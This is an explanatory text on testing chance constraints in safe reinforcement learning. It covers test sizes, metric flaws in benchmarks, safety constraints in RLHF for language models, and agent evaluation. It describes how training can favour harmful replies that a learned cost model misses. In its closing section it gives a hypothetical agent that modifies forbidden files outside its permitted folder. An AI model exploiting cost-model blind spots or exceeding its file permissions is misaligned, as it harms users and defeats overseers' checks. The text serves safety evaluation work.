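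This recursion is as pessimistic as the rectangular uncertainty sets described earlier, because it treats each state and step separately. In Moldovan and Abbeel's work, beliefs about different places can be linked, so a robot can learn about a place before going there. They also thought Nilim and El Ghaoui's robust method could not be used to constrain safety while optimising something else.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) combines a worst-case safety check with a separate reward, although it limits expected cost rather than the probability of failure. Its algorithm, SOOPER, keeps a set of models that fit the data so far and has a cautious backup policy. Before each action, it adds the cost already incurred to an upper estimate of the future cost of taking the action and then switching to the backup. If the total reaches the budget, the backup takes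 over immediately. Searching the whole set for the worst model would take too long, so SOOPER uses the central model and adds a cost wherever that model is uncertain.

Wendl and colleagues tested the method on a real remote-controlled race car that had to steer around tyres. By the end of five training runs, the car earned about twice the backup policy's reward, and its measured cost stayed within the limit throughout. Their theorem holds with probability at least 1 − δ, but δ is the chance that the set of models doesn't contain the true one, not the chance that the car hits a tyre. The implementation measures uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagree, which underestimates it wherever they all make the same mistake.

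### How many runs a test needs

Testing doesn't require a correct model, only runs that resemble real use. If the failure probability is p and runs are independent, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below δ, the designer needs enough clean runs that a policy with p = δ would produce them at most 5% of the time:

(1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below δ takes 299 independent runs without a failure for δ = 0.01, and 2,995 for δ = 0.001. The number of runs needed is roughly 3/δ. The 95% means that a policy whose failure probability is exactly δ would pass this test at most 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that this particular policy is safe, which also depends on what the designer knew beforehand.

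A failure during the test doesn't rule out a pass, but the designer then needs more runs to show that p is below 0.01:

| Failures | Runs needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.21% |
| 2 | 628 | 0.32% |
| 3 | 773 | 0.39% |

The designer has to choose one row before starting. Suppose the designer plans for 299 runs but continues to 473 if one of them fails. A policy with p = 0.01 then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

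To estimate p instead of testing it against a limit, the designer needs a confidence interval. Five failures in 500 runs give an observed rate of 1%, and the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. The textbook shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 0.1% to 1.9%, so its upper end, which matters most for safety, is too low. If no run fails, the shortcut gives an interval from zero to zero, even after only a few runs.

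Small tests also often reject policies that meet the limit. A policy with a true failure probability of 0.005, half the limit, completes 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. This is a problem for chance constraints because an optimiser tends to use all the failure probability it is allowed. If it uses all of it, p is exactly 0.01, and the policy will fail the test 95% of the time even though it meets the requirement. To have a 90% chance of passing, a policy would need a failure probability of about 1 in 2,800. With 10,000 runs, the test can allow up to 83 failures, and a policy with p = 0.0075 passes about 84% of the time. The designer should therefore choose the test size before setting the optimiser's δ.

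### Rare failures

The company that wanted at most one crash in 100,000 trips would need 299,572 trips without a crash. At ten minutes per trip, one vehicle would need nearly six years of continuous driving to complete them.

A designer who knows which conditions cause failures can test with fewer trips. Suppose crashes happen only in thick fog, which the vehicle meets on one trip in 1,000. Then 299 crash-free trips in fog are enough to show that fewer than 1% of foggy trips end in a crash, and so fewer than one trip in 100,000 overall. In a simulator, *importance sampling* applies the same idea more generally by making dangerous events more common and giving each resulting failure less weight. If the simulator puts fog on half of all trips instead of one in 1,000, a crash in fog counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a crash.

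Importance sampling relies here on the assumption that crashes happen only in fog. Clear trips are 99.9% of the total, and showing that they crash less than once in 100,000 takes as many runs as it would without importance sampling. The method is therefore poor at finding unknown dangers, although it is excellent for measuring known ones. It also depends on the simulator being right about what happens in fog. For very rare failures, the evidence therefore has to include more than a count of crashes, such as a physical limit on the vehicle's speed.

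### When conditions change

Test results apply to the mix of conditions in the test. In the earlier fog example, the vehicle's total crash probability was 0.049 with fog on 10% of trips, just inside the limit of 0.05. If a wet autumn brings fog on 20% of trips, the total is

0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.088

The policy, the vehicle and the crash probability in fog are the same as before. If the designer reports the failure rate for each condition separately, rather than a single overall rate, the operator can redo this calculation when the weather changes. More runs in the original conditions would only make the designer more certain of 0.049. Runs that share a morning's weather or a batch of tyres aren't independent, so 300 of them may give only as much information as far fewer independent runs.

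In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) test simulated robots under changed conditions, with goals and obstacles near the centre of the map in training and near the edges in the test. They also propose a correction for use after deployment. If a run costs more than its budget, a multiplier rises and makes actions with high predicted cost less likely in the next run. This lowered the mean cost in all five of their environments, but it also lowered the final return in four. Kwon and colleagues state that the correction doesn't guarantee that the budget is met. It also can't help with an irreversible failure, because the multiplier rises only after a run has gone over budget.

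Operators can at least keep counting failures. If p is still 0.01, the probability of 16 or more failures in 1,000 trips is just under 5%, so a count of 16 is a reasonable signal to stop and investigate. The count restarts when the policy changes, because the earlier trips used a different policy.

### Mean cost in published results

Most published results in safe reinforcement learning don't include the numbers needed to check a failure probability. OpenAI's Safety Gym set the pattern in 2019 with two safety measures, the average total cost of a run and the *cost rate*, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of steps. Its successor, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), includes costs for touching a pillar, entering a hazard zone, moving a vase and going too fast. Ji and colleagues divide the mean cost per run by a limit of 25, and a policy complies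 if the result is at most 1.

Suppose two policies both score 0.8, a mean cost of 20:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each run | Always 20 | 1,000 in 2% of runs, otherwise 0 |
| Runs with any cost | 100% | 2% |
| Runs with a cost above 25 | 0% | 2% |

Policy A always fails if failure means touching anything, but never fails if it means going over 25. Both policies have the same published score, so a reader can't use it to tell which one meets a chance constraint under either definition.

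Published results also show that a lower mean cost can go with more failed runs. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) reports the average cost of the worst half of runs as well as the mean. Its Circle2D task rewards a moving point for getting close to the centre of a forbidden region, with a cost limit of 5. On the easiest level, an algorithm called TRPO-Lag had a mean cost of 11.61 and a worst-half average of 23.23, twice the mean, so the other half of the runs must have had almost no cost. Two levels up, its mean and worst-half average were both 9.00, so every run must have had a cost of about 9, above the limit. The algorithm had learned to go straight through the forbidden region. On that level, another algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization, met the limit with a mean of 4.94, although its worst half averaged 6.35.

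Eckel and colleagues' main proposal is a measure of how long violations last during training, the *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC). For each run, they find the longest unbroken series of steps with a cost and divide its length by the length of the run. They then take the highest value in each batch of runs and average these values over a stage of training, usually including only the worst tenth. Eight unsafe steps in a row therefore count for more than eight separate ones. On the hardest Circle2D level, two algorithms had the same cost rate of 0.11, but their EMCCs in the last third of training were 0.20 and 0.50.

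EMCC is useful if harm grows with time in the danger zone, as with overheating, but it can't replace a failure probability. TRPO-Lag had the best late EMCC on three of the four levels, at about 0.2, because the shortest way through the forbidden region takes only about nine of the 50 steps. Eckel and colleagues recognise this and advise reading EMCC together with the mean cost. The highest value in a batch also tends to rise with the size of the batch. Two of their algorithms collected ten runs per batch and the other three only one, so the comparison favours those three.

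### Violation rates that count different things

Later benchmarks still mostly use the mean. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) call a policy safe if its mean cost over 128 runs is below 25. The "Safe%" column in their summary gives the share of tasks in which the mean cost was below the limit, not the share of safe runs. An algorithm called PPOLag scores 96%, or 23 of 24 tasks. They list using only expected cost as a limitation.

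The limits also vary. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses a limit of 10 on Safety-Gymnasium tasks instead of 25, following a benchmark for learning from recorded data. It averages over three training runs with 20 test runs each. Even if one of the three policies had no failures in its 20 test runs, that would rule out only failure probabilities above 14%.

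Stopping runs early can hide the problem completely. Some mean costs in *OmniSafe* (2023), a software library for safe reinforcement learning, are exactly 25.00 because the algorithms end a run when its cost reaches the limit of 25. Since no run's cost can exceed 25, the mean can be 25.00 only if every run reaches the limit.

Several recent papers publish a violation rate, but they define it differently. *CSPO* (2026) reports the share of training epochs in which the average cost was over the limit, so an epoch with many failed runs can count as safe. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) counts individual runs over the limit and also measures by how much they exceed it, but these are training runs, which come from a policy that keeps changing. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) comes closest to reporting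 a failure probability, because it gives the share of 100 separate test runs with a violation. A rate of zero in 100 runs is consistent with a true failure probability of up to 3%.

For robots that handle objects, *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) divides the number of violations by the number of opportunities for one, such as each grasp. This is fairer to a robot that does more work. The monitor resets after a violation, so it also counts repeated failures. The paper found that robots could complete a task and still break a safety rule on the way, for example by touching a clean bowl after raw food. To get a failure probability per run, a reader has to convert the violation rate. If 2% of grasps go wrong and a run has five independent grasps, 9.6% of runs contain a failure.

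To check a chance constraint, a reader needs the definition of failure, the length of a run, and, for each trained policy, the number of test runs and how many failed. Computing time is no longer a good reason to leave these out. Tomilin and colleagues' simulator reaches about a million steps per second on its faster tasks, so 2,995 runs of 1,000 steps would take about three seconds.

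## Applying the procedure to language models

A language model writes a reply one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It draws each token at random, using probabilities it calculates from the text so far. The model is therefore a policy, and a designer can apply the same steps to it as to the delivery vehicle.

### What counts as a run

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, describe writing a reply as an MDP. The state is the user's prompt plus the tokens written so far, an action is the next token, and a trajectory is one complete reply. The current state and the chosen token fully determine the next state, so the randomness comes from which prompt the model receives and how it samples tokens. The harm score applies to the whole reply, so it is assigned only after the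 last token.

A reply that is scored only once, at the end, can fail at most once. Assigning a cost of 1 to a harmful reply and 0 to any other would therefore turn a limit on expected cost into a chance constraint without a failure flag. Most of the methods below use other costs.

The designer still has to decide how long a run is. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, a conversation of 20 replies has an 18% chance of including at least one harmful reply. Most of the later work builds on the method in *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). *Safe RLHF* deals only with single replies and lists this among its limitations.

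Whether a model meets the limit also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose 1% of prompts ask for help with a crime, and a model complies with all of these but never writes anything harmful otherwise. Then 1% of its replies are harmful, so it meets a limit of δ = 0.01. The vehicle in the fog had a similar problem, but no one controls how often fog occurs, whereas a person who wants a harmful reply can send a dangerous prompt as often as they like. A separate limit for each prompt would exclude this model.

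### Safe RLHF

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, is a common way to train chatbots. Annotators compare pairs of replies, a *reward model* learns to predict which reply they prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its replies score well. A single reward model has to score both helpfulness and harm with one number. A full answer to a question about committing a crime is helpful to the person asking but harmful to others, so annotators have to weigh the help against the harm.

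Dai and colleagues collect the two judgements separately. Annotators check each reply against 14 categories of harm and label it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. They then rank replies to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train the reward model. The harm rankings and the labels train a *cost model*, which gives each reply a score C such that

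Pr[reply 1 ranks as more harmful than reply 2] = σ(C₁ − C₂)

Pr[an annotator labels the reply harmful] = σ(C)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A reply with a cost of 0 is equally likely to get either label. A cost of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance of the harmful label, and −2 to a 12% chance.

The original aim was for every reply to have a cost of at most 0, which would be an almost-sure constraint. This is difficult to enforce with reinforcement learning, so Dai and colleagues limited the average instead. They require E[C] ≤ −d, where the designer sets d in order to control how often the model writes harmful replies. Training then maximises

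E[R] − λ(E[C] + d)

and adjusts the multiplier λ along the way. It rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once the average is below it. This resembles the search for the right price of failure in dynamic programming, except that the price applies to average cost and changes while the policy is still learning.

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this on Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot from 2023. From the second round on, they also attacked the current model with prompts meant to provoke harmful replies and added the successful prompts to the training data. The test prompts covered all 14 categories and included some of the attacks. Annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's replies harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. The team also tried seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable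 multiplier.

The formulation is still in use three years after those results. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extended it to models that also take images as input, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a limit on expected harm as the standard objective.

### How an average can hide harmful replies

Suppose 90% of a model's replies have a cost of −2 and 10% have a cost of +10. The average is

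0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8

This satisfies a limit of 0, although one reply in ten is almost certainly harmful. The safe replies offset the harmful ones, just as savings can offset damage in a repair budget. Peng and colleagues call this *safety compensation*. Once the average is below the limit, the multiplier falls and training focuses on helpfulness.

A stricter limit on the average cost is of limited help. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) assumes that costs lie between −C_max and C_max. If C_max is 10, a model could have a cost of −10 on 99% of its replies and just above zero on the rest, for an average just above −9.9. To guarantee that no more than 1% of replies have a positive cost, the designer would therefore have to require an average of −9.9 or lower, which hardly any useful model could meet.

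The problem also shows up in measurements. Peng and colleagues tested a version of Alpaca-7B trained with Safe RLHF and found an average cost of −12.50, but 9.4% of its replies had a positive cost. When they applied Safe RLHF to a newer model, Llama3.2-3B, the average cost was −6.92 and 23.3% of replies had a positive cost. In another experiment, they started with a model that already met the average limit even though nearly half of its replies had a positive cost, and further training under that limit did not make it safer.

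### Limits that replace the average

Different limits give different verdicts on the model with costs of −2 and +10:

| Quantity | Value | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | −0.8 | 0 | Passes |
| 95% upper confidence bound on the average, from 1,000 replies | −0.6 | 0 | Passes |
| Average of max(C, 0) | 1 | 0 | Fails |
| CVaR over the worst 10% of replies | 10 | 0 | Fails |
| Probability of a positive cost | 0.1 | 0.01 | Fails |
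| Highest cost | 10 | 0 | Fails |

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) use the confidence bound in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains a model against a pessimistic estimate of its average cost, then tests it on prompts held back from training. If the upper confidence bound on the average cost is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. It returns a model whose average cost is above the limit with probability at most δ.

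This δ is the chance of a mistake about the average, not the chance of a harmful reply. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF as offering a "high-confidence probabilistic safety guarantee", which makes the difference easy to miss. More test data would only make the model in the table more likely to pass.

Peng and colleagues remove the offsetting by replacing C with max(C, 0), so a very safe reply counts the same as one that is just safe enough. In each batch of training replies, their method (RePO) trains only for helpfulness on replies with a cost of 0 or less, and adds a penalty on the others. The penalty's weight never falls. The average of max(C, 0) is zero only if no reply has a positive cost, so a limit of exactly zero is an almost-sure constraint covering every prompt. A limit above zero is again a limit on an average.

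After training with RePO, 3.9% of Alpaca-7B's replies had a positive cost, compared with 9.4% for Safe RLHF on the same test, and its average helpfulness score was higher than before training. The formulation requires the share of replies with a positive cost to be zero, so training did not fully meet the constraint.

Another option is to compare the new model with an older reference model. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) sorts each model's costs from lowest to highest. If the new model's cost is no higher than the reference model's at every point in the order, its share of replies with costs above any given threshold is no higher either. This is like setting a chance constraint at every threshold at once, but the reference model determines the limits, so if half of its replies are harmful, half of the new model's may be too.

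The constraint they train with is weaker. It adds up the gaps at the points where the new model's cost is lower, ignores the points where its cost is higher, and requires the total to reach a minimum. Suppose the reference model has a cost of −1 on 90% of replies and +5 on the other 10%. The model in the table improves on it by 1 at 90% of the points, for a total of 0.9, which would meet a minimum of 0.5 even though the cost of the worst replies has doubled. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a large total doesn't guarantee that the new model is better at every point. They also let the designer weight the points. Putting all the weight on the worst 10%, as CVaR does, would give this model a total of zero, so it would fail.

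*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) also uses CVaR, but applies it to the reward, so training improves the replies with the lowest rewards. Those replies may be harmful or just dull. Changing the reward can also change which replies count as the worst, so the method fails the reward-independence test.

### A chance constraint on lost ground

*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) addresses the problem that training a chatbot on a new task can undo its earlier safety training. It takes 5,000 prompts with known safe replies and measures Δ, the drop in the log-probability that the model gives to each safe reply. An example fails if Δ is above 0.1, which means that the safe reply has become at least about 10% less likely. At most 5% of the examples may fail, so the constraint limits the probability of such a drop, not the probability of a harmful reply.

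A yes-or-no count gives a training algorithm no direction in which to improve, so they replace it with a ramp that is never lower than the count. At their settings, the ramp works out to 10 × max(Δ, 0), and its average must be at most 0.05. The average of max(Δ, 0) must therefore be at most 0.005. This is once more a limit on an average, but of a quantity that can't be negative, so Markov's inequality turns it into a valid limit on the probability:

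Pr[Δ > 0.1] ≤ 0.005/0.1 = 0.05

Each training step follows the best direction for the new task, with the smallest correction needed to keep the constraint satisfied. The guarantee assumes exact measurements over all the examples, but training uses small random batches, so some violations can occur.

To test the method, Entesari and Fazlyab trained models on ordinary tasks with data in which half of the examples were harmful. A classifier then judged each model's replies to 700 harmful prompts. These are the results when the task was to label the sentiment of short texts:

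| Model | Harmful replies before the task | After ordinary training | After constrained training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% |

The constraint preserved the starting level of safety. But the share of harmful replies was seven times 5% for one model and fifteen times 5% for the other, so "at most 5% violations" does not mean that at most 5% of replies are harmful. The constraint also reduced performance on harder tasks. On school mathematics, the constrained Qwen model got 26.7% of the answers right, compared with 63.3% after ordinary training.

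Entesari and Fazlyab suggest that future work score the model's own replies. The failure event could then be a harmful reply, which is much closer to what a designer wants to limit.

### Almost-sure safety while the model writes

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, leave the trained model as it is and control how it writes. Their method, InferenceGuard, adds the remaining harm budget to the state, much like the fuel gauge in anytime-constrained problems. It works in four steps:

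1. The model writes several possible continuations, each a block of tokens.
2. A small neural network predicts, for each continuation, whether the finished reply will stay within the budget and how useful it will be.
3. InferenceGuard gives a very large penalty to continuations that it expects to exceed the budget, and keeps the best of the rest.
4. It repeats this until the reply is complete.

Their theorem assumes that costs are never negative and that the problem has a solution with a finite total cost when exceeding the budget carries an infinite penalty. Under these assumptions, the best policy stays within the budget with probability one. The first assumption doesn't hold for the raw scores of Dai and colleagues' cost model, which are negative for harmless text, so a designer would have to replace negative scores with zero. The second in effect requires that the model be able to produce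 a safe reply.

The working version approximates the ideal policy with a finite penalty, a limited number of continuations and a predictor that can be wrong. On test prompts from a public safety dataset, 91.04% of replies stayed within the budget when the underlying model was Alpaca-7B, and 100% did when it was Beaver-7B-v3, which had already been trained with Safe RLHF. The 9% failure rate for Alpaca-7B does not contradict the theorem about probability one, which applies to the ideal policy. "Safe" here also means a total cost of at most 10 according to a learned model, and human annotators may judge safety differently.

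### Whether annotators keep harm apart from helpfulness

A cost model trained only on harm judgements formally passes the reward-independence test, because the reward does not appear in the constraint. In practice, helpfulness can still influence the cost through the annotators, who may, for example, rank a fluent, well-organised reply as less harmful than a clumsy one with the same content.

The published evidence on this is encouraging but indirect. Dai and colleagues found that annotators agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. The researchers approved at least 90% of the separate judgements and less than 80% of the combined ones. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes an earlier version of the data, reported no significant correlation between the helpfulness reward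 and the safety label.

Higher agreement shows that separate questions are easier to answer consistently, but annotators who agree could still share the same bias. A lack of correlation is also weak evidence, because a bias could cancel out a real relationship. A better experiment would show annotators pairs of replies with the same dangerous content, one well written and one badly written, and check whether the harm labels differ.

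The reward can also influence the cost by affecting which replies are labelled. In Safe RLHF, each round's annotators judge replies from the current model, which earlier training has already pushed towards a high reward. With a different reward, the annotators in the second and third rounds would see different replies, so the cost model would learn different scores and the feasible set could change. A designer who wants reward-independence should therefore fix the cost model before the final round of training and keep it when the reward changes.

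### When the cost model is wrong

A limit on the share of replies with a positive *learned* cost becomes a limit on harmful replies only after an allowance for errors:

Pr[harmful] ≤ Pr[C > 0] + Pr[harmful and C ≤ 0]

Suppose 1% of a model's replies have a positive cost, and 5% of the rest are harmful replies that the cost model misses. The last term is then 0.99 × 0.05, so between 4.95% and 5.95% of all replies are harmful. If the model were trained until no reply had a positive cost, 5% of its replies would still be harmful, assuming the miss rate stayed the same.

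When Dai and colleagues trained one cost model on the data from all three rounds, it matched the annotators' safe-or-harmful labels on 85.83% of test replies. If every error were a miss and the error rate stayed the same after the language model was trained, the last term could be as high as 14%. But the error rate may well change, because training favors replies with a high reward and a low cost, and a harmful reply that the cost model misses can have both.

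Measured safety depends heavily on the choice of judge and prompts. Peng and colleagues scored their final Alpaca-7B model with the same cost model they used in training, and 96.08% of its replies passed. On a mostly different set of prompts, GPT-4 rated 72.03% of the replies as safe. Safe RLHF scored 90.58% with the cost model and 51.16% with GPT-4. RePO scored higher with both judges, which supports ranking it above Safe RLHF on safety. The gap between the judges can't be attributed entirely to errors in the cost model, because the prompts differ and GPT-4 also makes mistakes. Still, neither judge's percentages are, on their own, a reliable estimate of how often either model does harm.

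The remedy is to have people label a fresh sample of the finished model's replies, including those the cost model rates as safe. If 299 randomly chosen replies with a cost of 0 or less contain no harmful ones, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such replies are harmful. Annotators disagree about safety in about a third of cases, so the designer also has to choose a rule in advance, such as counting a reply as harmful if any one of three annotators does.

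### Models that act with tools

A language model that can run programs, edit files or send messages is an *agent*, and its runs resemble the delivery vehicle's more than a chatbot's. The state includes the files and accounts the agent can reach, and an action can be a whole command whose result may be uncertain. Some failures, such as deleting the only copy of a file, are irreversible.

On the other hand, failure can be easier to define. For example, a computer log can show whether the agent changed a file outside its assigned folder, without annotators or a learned cost, and regardless of how well the agent did its task. A flag can record the first such change in a run, and the share of runs with the flag set is a direct estimate of the failure probability.

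Suppose an agent attempts 40 tasks ten times each and changes a forbidden file in 12 of the 400 runs. The failure rate is 3%, and if the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.6% to 5.2%. But suppose all 12 failures come from two tasks in which the permitted folder lacks a file the agent needs. The agent then fails in 60% of the runs on those two tasks and in none of the others. If such tasks make up 20% of real work instead of 5%, the failure rate will be about 12%, well above the interval.

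The 3% also applies only to the tools, permissions, time limits and safeguards in the test. If the evaluators switched off a filter that the released product includes, the figure applies to the agent without the filter. It may still be useful for deciding how much the filter has to catch. If the real product gives the agent more time or access to more folders, the test may understate the risk.

Comparing two agents on the same tasks with the same permissions requires fewer assumptions than estimating either agent's failure rate in use. To estimate that rate, evaluators have to sample tasks from the work the agent will actually do and consider people who try to make it fail. A random sample of ordinary tasks may include no such attempts, in which case even a long record without failures would not show how likely they are to succeed.
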